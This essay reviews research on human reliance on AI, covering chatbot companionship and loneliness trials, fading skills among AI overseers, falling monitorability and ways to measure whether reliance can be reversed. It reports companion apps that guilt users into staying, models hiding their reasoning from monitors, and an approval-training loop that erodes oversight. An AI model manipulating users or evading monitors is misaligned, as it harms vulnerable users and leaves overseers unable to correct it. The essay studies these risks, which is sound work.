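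A two-week Canadian trial asked students to text a chatbot, text another student or keep a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, although the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended. Two weeks with a sympathetic chatbot evidently didn't make most of its users dependent on it. De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, that may have made it less comforting.

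*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Neither the assigned mode nor the assigned type of conversation had a detectable effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, though people often cite the trial as evidence that ChatGPT makes its users lonely.

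People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Because they chose how much to use it, they may have been worse off to begin with. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

OpenAI researchers led by Jason Phang published a companion analysis of ChatGPT use. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a news summary of both studies, reports that they found less loneliness, but also less contact with other people and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among those who chatted for longest. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the fall in loneliness might only reflect the time of year.

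### A year on Character.AI

Friendships rarely lapse in four weeks, so longer studies are more relevant to the nurse's case, even if they don't assign people to groups. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

People who used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to use them more a year later, confide in them more and rely on them more for company. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Reliance that reinforces itself would produce this pattern, but so would chatbots getting better at conversation during the year.

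Users who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person. The link is weak, and intensity of use accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in face-to-face contact. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues asked about contact only in the second survey, so a man who had seen two friends a month for ten years would look the same in these data as a man who went from two friends a week to two a month after he started using Character.AI.

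By the second survey, a year later, 108 of the 439 users had stopped using chatbots. A quarter is a large share if chatbots are hard to give up, but heavier users were less likely to stop. A user whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of still using them. The study measured contact with other people only once, so it can't show whether those who stopped saw more of other people afterwards.

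The heaviest users were also less likely to answer the second survey. About 60% of the original participants had left the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence. The study may therefore be missing the people whose reliance had become most entrenched.

### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

People could also come to rely more on a chatbot because they want it more, whether or not their friendships have weakened. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this by varying how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They did so by adding or subtracting a pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, simulated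 emotion and showed interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults was assigned one of five versions and talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster among users of the warm versions. Those users also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, even though four weeks of conversations had not detectably improved anyone's psychological or social health.

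Participants still enjoyed the warm versions, so this only resembles the pattern in some addictions, where people go on wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points over the month. The rest of their lead disappeared because people came to like the cold versions more. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew that their daily conversations were about to end, and many people feel similarly when a regular activity such as an evening class ends.

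More worryingly, people's sense of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week, while they grew more attached. Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, partly by asking whether people wanted to take problems to the AI between sessions. It grew faster among those who talked about their personal lives than among those who discussed politics, with the gap between them widening from 7 points after one week to 10 after four.

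People became most attached to moderately warm versions of a chatbot and liked the warmest less. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over a quarter of the way from neutral to the warmest version. A company that sets its chatbot's warmth by asking which answers people prefer on first reading will overestimate how much they will like it after a month.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

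Companion apps can also keep people by making it unpleasant to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms that found manipulative messages on all of them when users tried to end a conversation. Some appealed to guilt, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them from leaving. In tests on members of the public, such messages kept people in the conversation longer.

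De Freitas's explanation is that people have separate motives for seeking comfort and for giving it. A chatbot that seems hurt engages both, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need her. A researcher on the Canadian trial told UBC News that with ordinary chatbots "you never have the chance to give something back", which she thought might be why texting a person worked better. A chatbot that pleads with the user to stay imitates this missing part of friendship by appearing to need something from her.

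This kind of guilt can affect a user on the first evening, before any friendship has suffered. Even if a company deleted every message that prompts it, the nurse would still not be calling her sister. The guilt and the loss of human ties would be linked if looking after a chatbot used up care that a person would otherwise have given to people. De Freitas predicts that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will withdraw more from others, even after allowing for the comfort they get from it. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after. His account would need changing if researchers found that such people become more sociable once they have something to care for, as some do after getting a dog.

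### When the companion changes overnight

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for all its users at once, which gives researchers an unplanned test of withdrawal. In 2023 Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and OpenAI later replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. De Freitas and others compared what people wrote on Reddit before and after each change.

Both changes made users angry, but Replika's users reacted more like bereaved people. They expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often wrote that their companion's personality had gone completely. For both products, users who had described the chatbot as a partner were the most likely to long for the old version.

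Replika users told the same researchers that they expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology, including a favourite game character or a car, but less than that of a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about, including strangers.

Grief is part of what makes it hard to give up a companion chatbot, and it can be severe. But a person can grieve for a companion without having lost anyone else, just as a widow with a dozen close friends still grieves for her husband. The sign of self-entrenching reliance would be having nobody left to turn to afterwards. The Reddit posts don't settle whether this happened, because they record what people wrote online, not whether they contacted anyone offline. People who called an old friend after the loss may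 also be underrepresented, since they had less reason to keep posting about it.

Chatbots also remained available after both changes. Replika's users could keep using the altered companion, try a different app, or return to people, and for many, returning to people would have been the hardest choice.

### Two weeks without AI

In the summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a withdrawal test with people who used AI mainly for practical tasks. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They assigned 306 of them to go without AI for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

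| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in standard deviations | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 3% |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 higher | 2% |
| How often they met people in person | 0.18 higher | 2% |
| Social interactions each day | 0.15 higher | 1% |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 higher | 8% |
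| Time spent working each day | 0.05 lower | 58% |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | 0.16 lower | 2% |

A change of a tenth of a standard deviation would move an average person to about the 54th percentile of the group. Few people would notice that in themselves. General mood and well-being didn't clearly change.

When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group about their social lives, about two-fifths described an improvement and as many described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. A similar share said the improvement came from spending less time on their devices. That second explanation is not specific to AI, and trials in which people gave up social media also found that they socialised more offline. A comparison group that gave up some other absorbing app would help separate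 the two explanations.

The participants knew which group they were in, and someone paid to give up AI may look harder for benefits. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

These people quickly regained social contact. The gap in daily socialising between the groups widened throughout the two weeks, and the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. They also said they were using it less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups. If the loop were strong, they would have gone back to using AI more, and there is no sign of that here.

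People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from stopping, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. This could mean that AI displaces human contact gradually, so long-standing users have more of it to regain. If the displacement were also hard to undo, these users should have struggled most to regain that contact, yet they benefited the most. Long-standing users may also differ in other ways, since account age was not randomly assigned.

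All this evidence comes from people who had mostly used AI for work and practical questions and could still ask their colleagues and families. The nurse would find it harder to stop, and a heavy Character.AI user whose friends had stopped inviting him would find it harder still. He wouldn't necessarily have to win back the same friends. The Canadian students became less lonely after two weeks of texting someone new, although the pairs had first met briefly in person.

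## Overseeing AI with skills that AI use may weaken

The nurse knows that she rings her sister less often than she used to, but someone who checks an AI system's work may not notice their skills weakening, because a mistake they miss looks to them like correct work.

Suppose an AI drafts 100 reports a month, and ten of them contain a serious error. The overseer catches eight of the ten in her first year and concludes that the AI gets about 8% of its reports wrong. After three years of checking reports and writing none, she catches only four, so six bad reports a month get past her instead of two. The AI's error rate hasn't changed, but it now seems to be 4%, so she reads the reports more quickly.

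An overseer needs her skill while the AI is still running, to recognise that it is going wrong, and again afterwards if she has to do the work herself. The driver with the spare navigation unit needed to know the streets only after the unit failed, and that failure was hard to miss. If the overseer's skill fades far enough, she may no longer recognise the AI's mistakes and so may never see a reason to stop using it.

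People rely on AI slightly less after seeing it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for the chance to use an AI tool to earn a reward. Those who had seen it make one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Errors reduce reliance only among people who can see them.

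### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described most of this problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

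An operator who takes over needs to be better than average because something has already gone wrong, but she has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. A practised operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects too far the other way and sets the output swinging. She then has trouble telling whether the fault or her own handling is causing the swings.

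In 1983, many operators of automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants depended on skills from that experience, which later operators would never have. Oversight of AI may now depend on earlier experience in the same way. Most people who oversee AI learned the work without it, so a study of them could find few problems and still be a poor guide to how their replacements will perform.

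Monitoring an automated plant is hard even for someone who has kept all her skills. Experiments have shown that people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

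Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, no amount of practice will give the person a sound way to judge which decisions to accept. She called judging them "an impossible task". An overseer of AI can therefore fail because their skill has faded or because nobody ever had enough skill, and only faded skill is a sign of self-entrenching reliance.

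She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. But simulators can't prepare operators for faults that nobody has thought of, and the most reliable systems may need the most training because they give operators the least practice. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual, evidently because the operators wanted to stay in practice. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea of irony to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can make a problem worse.

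### How overseeing agents might wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. These agents carry out long tasks, such as reorganising a company's files, and ask a person to approve some of the actions. The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It reports no measurements of its own, so each step of its argument depends on the studies it cites.

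Oversight starts to fail when an agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. A person who has to keep clicking "approve" stops looking closely. A study by Dhanorkar and others, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, documents part of this. Experienced developers in the study treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts don't show that the developers had lost skill, because a developer could take them on her first day with an agent.

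Mitchell and colleagues next argue that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs. Researchers have tested for this in other kinds of work, with mixed results, such as those from the Polish and Norwegian endoscopists. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the small MIT study of essay writing. None of the people studied oversaw an agent, so the claim about overseers is an inference.

People with weaker skills probably miss more of an agent's mistakes, but this is also an inference. The closest evidence comes from the airline pilots in the simulator, and there is no earlier test to compare their results with.

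The argument ends with what Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential feedback loop. Companies train AI partly on what people approve. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will produce more such summaries, and the next overseer will find it harder to spot a bad plan. Boredom alone could drive this loop, even if no one lost any skill. The loop would weaken if developers relied less on human approval, and Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from AI. They see that shift as another reason not to count on people to correct AI.

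A person who reviews an AI agent's code all day gets plenty of practice at reviewing code but loses practice at writing it. This makes her a worse overseer only if reviewing code well depends on being able to write it.

### Professionals on their own fading skills

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in themselves. When describing how they checked the output, 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources and 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI cited.

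If losing a skill also lowers a person's confidence, this pattern suggests that she will check less even though she needs to check more. But Lee and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't show that anyone's confidence or habits changed. Thinking less can also be sensible when a task needs little critical thought, such as having a chatbot correct the spelling in an email.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 hospital staff through observation and interviews during their first year with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But the researchers saw one dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the plans, stop after one or two plans, where she would once have drafted three or four by hand. A senior doctor told them, "My intuition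 is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

At one workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. The dosimetrists managed it but took longer than they used to. The researchers call the exercise informal, and two or so people can't show much. They quote one of the dosimetrists as having "unlearned some optimizations", but label the speaker as a physicist, so it isn't clear who said it. Samir Passi co-wrote both this study and the position paper on agents, which borrows the phrase "intuition rust" from the study, so the two are not independent support for the same idea.

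Some of the staff noticed the decline and took steps to counter it, but most took none. One made a plan without the AI every week. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet made people think before they saw the AI's answer, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend and call "pre-commitment".

Engineers who build AI have similar worries. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude, the company's AI, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. One engineer worried less about working without AI than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". Another compared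 Claude to Google Maps, which they had once used only for unfamiliar routes and now used even for their daily commute.

Their colleagues disagreed about how much this matters. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. Another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was before AI. Even if it doesn't, the worry about supervision remains, because a supervisor needs to understand code for as long as AI writes it.

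The company's records show that people stepped in less while using its coding agent between February and August 2025. The average longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and people's messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. The records don't show whether this was because the AI needed less correction or because people stopped looking as closely.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name and later asks how much AI they used twelve months ago. Employees might exaggerate the benefits of a product their employer sells, so their worries are somewhat more believable than their praise.

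None of these reports can establish that anyone's skill has changed. People can misjudge their own abilities, as the Montreal drivers did, and may underrate them. A physicist who sees the AI produce better plans than his own might lose faith in his intuition even though it is as good as ever. People also can't tell an interviewer about errors they didn't notice.

### How people cope when the AI is wrong

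*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring error detection. Liu reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants to see how well people did when an AI's advice was wrong. In a chess study, performance fell sharply after the AI's advice got worse, then partly recovered within ten trials. Misleading advice also harmed judgements about art and skin conditions. The people least affected by bad advice about art tended to do worse when the advice was good, so some of them were probably resisting the advice whether or not it was right.

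Liu's method separates what a person knows from how far the AI leads her astray. Take only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *B* be the share the person gets right before seeing its advice, and *CP* the share she gets right afterwards. The effect of the advice is

$$\Delta = CP - B$$

Suppose an overseer scores 70% before the advice and 55% after it, so Δ is −15 points. If a year later she scores 55% and 40%, Δ is still −15. The AI misleads her no more than it did, but she knows less before she sees the advice, so she needs practice. If she instead scores 70% and 40%, she has kept her skill but defers to the AI more, so she needs to change that habit.

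Liu didn't follow people through months of AI use, so the results can't show which of these happens to overseers. They do cast some doubt on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that overseers learn to recognise when their attention is flagging. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but no better at the task when the AI was wrong, and learning to notice flagging attention might have the same limitation.

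### Agents that do more and reveal less

Agents are taking over some of the work that overseers would need to practise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how far agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

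A researcher whose agent fails three times out of four still has to write a lot of code, so her coding skill is unlikely to weaken much. A researcher whose agent checks training runs correctly four times out of five does much less of the checking herself, but still has to spot the one check in five that the agent gets wrong. Checking training runs is also a kind of oversight, so people who delegate it are handing over some of the oversight as well as the work.

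The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models before release, has found that they are getting harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. For instance, recent models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the decline has been faster than they anticipated.

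These findings mean that overseers need more skill than before, though they concern the models and aren't evidence that people are losing skills. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods people can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. An overseer who can't see an AI's reasoning has to judge its answer by what she knows about the subject.

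### When an institution can't take the work back

Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers who decide claims by hand. The office gives this work to an AI, and the law allows a minister to return it to the staff at any time. Eight years later, only 20 of the staff have ever decided a claim. If the minister learns that the AI has been treating disabled people unfairly, those 20 can handle a tenth of the claims, and the other claims must wait or go through the faulty system. The 20 are also the people most likely to have noticed the unfairness.

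If each remaining experienced caseworker can train two colleagues a year, and those colleagues can then train others at the same rate, the office needs a little over two years to get back to 200. If only two remain, it needs a little over four. If none remain, the office has to work out how to do the job again from old files. The minister's legal power is the same in all three cases, but it is much less useful in the last.

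Jan Kulveit and others wrote about this danger across a whole society in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out a sequence in which authority passes to AI, people lose real influence, and they then lose any realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence, and only the last makes the disempowerment permanent. Studies of fading skill bear mainly on that last step, and the evidence on relearning gives little reason to expect a permanent loss while some people still know the work.

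Small professions are more at risk because they could lose a skill altogether within a generation, as their members retire. Ehsan and colleagues put the number of radiation oncologists in the United States at about 5,000, and say that some specialties have only 200 to 300 people nationally.

Unlike the driver, an institution can pay people to stay in practice, but it has to justify the cost. When a member of the radiation staff argued for time to plan by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

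### Whether checking needs the same skill as doing

AI can do much of the overseeing. AISI notes that having one advanced agent review another's actions and reasoning is already typical. An AI monitor doesn't lose concentration after half an hour, and it may also give human reviewers better practice. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a person can review 200. If she picks them at random, she will see a harmful action about once every five days. If a monitor flags 200 that include eight of the ten, she will see eight a day and learn much more about what harmful actions look like.

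However, she won't see the two that the monitor misses, and she may come to assume that harmful actions always look like the ones it flags. The monitor also has less evidence to use when agents reveal less of their reasoning. And someone has to notice if the monitor stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

Another reply is that people can judge work they couldn't do themselves, as restaurant critics do. Bainbridge cites research showing that simple pictures of a control panel were enough to train people to detect some faults. One Anthropic engineer praised Claude for tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". If checking is a separate skill, an overseer can maintain it by checking, without practicing the rest of the job.

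The pictures worked only for faults that show on a panel once it has settled, and learning to recognise known faults didn't prepare people for unknown ones. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind on finding bugs. How well people can check work they didn't do depends largely on whether there is a right answer to compare it with. An accountant can check a total without having prepared the accounts. But Ehsan and colleagues point out that five different approaches to a radiation plan may all be valid. Clinicians probably learn to tell a good plan from a passable one by making plans.

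Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers directly by planting known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them could take a break, change tasks or retrain. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The falling bids in the experiment on AI errors suggest that she was right about the loss of trust. Employers could reduce this problem by telling overseers afterwards which errors were planted. Overseers would then also know how many planted errors there had been to find. With ten planted errors a month, the overseer of the 100 reports could have seen her catch rate fall from 80% to 40% during the years when she thought the AI was improving.

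## How to measure whether reliance can be reversed

Planted errors would have shown that the overseer was getting worse at checking reports, but her employer wouldn't know whether a few weeks of practice could restore her skill. To find out, somebody has to take the AI away, let her practise and keep measuring how well she checks reports.

### What a full test needs

Suppose an agency employs 200 translators who have never used AI. It tests them all unaided, gives AI to a random half for a year and then takes it away. Everyone works without AI for another six weeks. These are their invented scores out of 100:

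| When | Translators given AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year starts | 70, unaided | 70, unaided |
| End of the year | 80, with AI | 72, unaided |
| The day the AI goes | 57, unaided | 72, unaided |
| After six weeks of practice | 72, unaided | 72, unaided |

The scores before the year show that the groups started at the same level and that the AI group had a skill it could lose. The scores at the end of the year show how much the AI helped while people had it. On the day the AI group loses access to the AI, it is 15 points behind.

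Without a comparison group, the agency would subtract 57 from 70 and conclude that its translators had lost 13 points, missing the 2 points that another year of ordinary work would have added. It would also announce a full recovery at 70, when the translators were still 2 points below where they would have been. Both groups need to take the same number of tests, because people get better at a test by repeating it.

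Few studies test whether lost skills recover. Pedersen and colleagues measured polyp detection by endoscopists in Norway before, during and after AI use, but they had no comparison group and didn't track recovery over time. The Turkish school trial had a comparison group, but nobody retested the students after a period of practice.

The agency should also record how many hours people practise and how many people give up, since a loss of skill isn't reversible in any useful sense if few people would accept the effort needed to recover it. At the end, it could let the translators use the AI again. If those who had lost the most skill then used it most, that would be some evidence that being less able to work without the AI leads to more use.

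### Point-weeks

A shortfall can be deep, long or both. One way to combine the two is to add up the points lost in each week:

$$\text{cost} = \int_0^T \big[c(t) - a(t)\big]\,dt$$

Here *a* is the average unaided score of the people who had AI, *c* is the comparison group's score, and *T* is how long the researchers keep testing. A 15-point shortfall that closes steadily over six weeks averages 7.5 points and adds up to 45 point-weeks. A 15-point shortfall that never closes reaches 45 point-weeks in three weeks and 780 in a year, and the total keeps rising for as long as the person works without AI.

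The two cases look identical on the day the AI is removed. After a week, the shortfalls are 12.5 and 15 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At six weeks, the shortfalls are 0 and 15 points, and about eight people in each group would be enough. With the same budget, researchers will therefore often learn more by following a few people for longer than by testing many people for a week.

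The total also doesn't show how deep the shortfall was or how long it lasted. A 1-point shortfall that lasts 45 weeks adds up to the same 45 point-weeks, but no client would notice it, while a translator who scores 57 might lose her clients in the first two weeks. Researchers should report the deepest shortfall and the time people take to reach an acceptable standard alongside the total.

### Why the usual measures miss this

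Accuracy with AI doesn't show how much skill people have lost. The translators scored 80 with AI at the end of the year, and would have done so whether their own skill stood at 72 or 57. Hours of use don't help much either, because someone who uses AI for an hour a day could be copying answers or working through them with it as a tutor. Trust is also a poor measure, since the driver with the spare navigation unit would have forgotten the streets even if she had distrusted its directions.

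Satisfaction may even be higher when reliance is more harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given straight after a reply comes too early to reflect that regret.

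Companies also look for dependence in what users type. Anthropic treats phrases such as "I can't get through my day without you" as signs of it, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's study found such reliance in 1 in 2,500 interactions. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, or 1.2 million people by The Decoder's calculation. The two rates aren't comparable, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of users, who may each have dozens of conversations a week. Neither rate includes people who depend on AI without saying so, some of whom may not realize it until they lose access.

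Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. They also don't regard every lost skill as disempowering, and give celestial navigation as an example of a skill people can harmlessly lose once they have GPS. The US Navy seems to disagree, since it resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015. A tester can avoid most of this disagreement over which skills matter by choosing abilities that people would need to notice the tool failing or to keep working without it.

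### Counting calls instead of points

Researchers can't test friendship with an exam, but they can count how often someone like the nurse rings her sister. For a few weeks before she gets a chatbot, they could record how often she meets or talks to people and who gets in touch first. Each evening they could ask whether anything had upset her and whom she had told. They should measure willingness to seek help separately from social contact, because a person can spend all day among colleagues and confide in none of them.

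After a year, researchers would take the chatbot away and measure the same things again. The recovery stage needs a task, such as contacting two people a week, because the nurse doesn't practise friendship just by going without a chatbot. Researchers would have to count the replies she gets as well as the messages she sends. If her calls to her sister had fallen from three a week to one a month, then climbed steadily back to three a week over twelve weeks, she would have made about 17 fewer calls during those twelve weeks than at her original rate.

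New friends make the result harder to interpret. A chatbot user's total contact with other people might return to its old level while her sister still isn't speaking to her, and whether that counts as recovery depends on what she wanted from her sister. It seems best to report old ties and total contact separately. The comparison group matters here too, because friendships also lapse when people move or have children, and without that group researchers would attribute every lapse to the chatbot.

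### The Resilience Stress Test

The Resilience Stress Test is Liu's method for studying how people cope when an AI's advice is wrong. It measures people, and it includes a way of scoring loss and recovery over time. Performance at each moment, *q*(*t*), is divided by performance before the AI got worse, *q*₀, and the average loss is subtracted from 1:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left[1 - \frac{q(t)}{q_0}\right]_+ dt$$

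The small plus sign means only shortfalls count, so a good week can't offset a bad one. A score of 1 means no loss.

Liu tried this on an existing chess experiment with 30 rounds. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after round 20. These players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five rounds, and 32.8% in the last five. The last two figures are 30% and 47% of their earlier level, so *FR* is 0.385. Of the 48 players Liu scored individually, only about 4 got back to 90% of their earlier level.

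The players also chose a move before seeing the advice, and the quality of those first choices barely changed. They were following bad advice rather than getting worse at chess, so the experiment measured over-reliance and not the loss of the skill they would fall back on. The baseline is also a problem, because the 69.6% came from players with a good AI. A player who sensibly ignored the AI after round 20 and played at her own level could still have scored below 1, just because she no longer had good help.

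Liu's other checks give a strong reason to test people before they get advice. In a trip-planning study with six versions of the task, success on the cases where the AI was wrong ranged from 21% to 72%. The planners' scores had differed almost as much before they saw any advice, so someone who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that misleading advice did far more damage in some versions than in others. Across all six versions, the advice lowered the average only from 47.3% to 45.7%. Misleading advice lowered the average from 51% to 34% in judgements about art, and from 51% to 44% in judgements about skin conditions.

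Researchers could adapt the formula to withdrawal by removing the AI instead of making it worse, and by using unaided scores throughout. With the comparison group's 72 as the baseline, the translators who recover would score 0.90 over six weeks, and translators who never recovered would score 0.79. Over a year, the scores would be 0.99 and 0.79. Liu wants researchers to state the length of the test with every score because it changes the result so much.

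### Making a tool more available, then less

Krakauer's proposal to raise and then lower a tool's availability for the same people would test directly for hysteresis, which a single withdrawal can't do. A firm might allow its AI on one day a week, then two, and so on up to five, then reduce it a day at a time to none. If people's skill at two days a week is much lower on the way down than it was on the way up, their earlier, heavier use is still limiting their skill.

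The firm would have to wait a long time at each step because skills lag behind changes in practice. If it changed the number of days every month, people would score lower on the way down even if their skills were fully reversible and just needed longer to return. Krakauer estimates that an unused mental skill takes about 48 days to go through half of its eventual decline. Waiting about 144 days at each step, three times as long, would let about seven-eighths of the change happen. With ten steps, the experiment would take nearly four years.

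Comparing two groups could test reversibility faster. One group would go from five days of access a week to three, and the other from none to three. If days of access are a fair stand-in for availability, both groups would end at 0.6. At that level, Krakauer's model predicts that people with different histories can stay far apart for good. If the groups were steadily converging after six months, that would be evidence against the model. Krakauer also suggests giving two classes the same courses in opposite orders, one starting with the tool and the other ending with it. This would test never-skilling, and schools could run it without depriving either class of anything.

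### Tests of what the model says

AI companies have a much quicker test, which scores a model's replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one for emotional reliance. Another language model graded whether replies broke the company's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed 50.7% of the time, and the 3 October version passed 97.6%.

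OpenAI has since made the test harder by having software play a user through a long conversation that changes with the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of messages that complied with policy was 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models haven't steadily improved. Even when most messages comply, many conversations can contain a violation. If violations fell at random, a model that complied 95.3% of the time would break the policy at least once in about 62% of conversations with 20 replies. However, the conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

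OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 91% on invented prompts for voice conversations, compared with 72% for the older voice model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test for users under 18, with whom the model must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has published tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of Claude's tendency to flatter, but not of whether reliance can be reversed. The mental-health part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but has no heading for emotional reliance.

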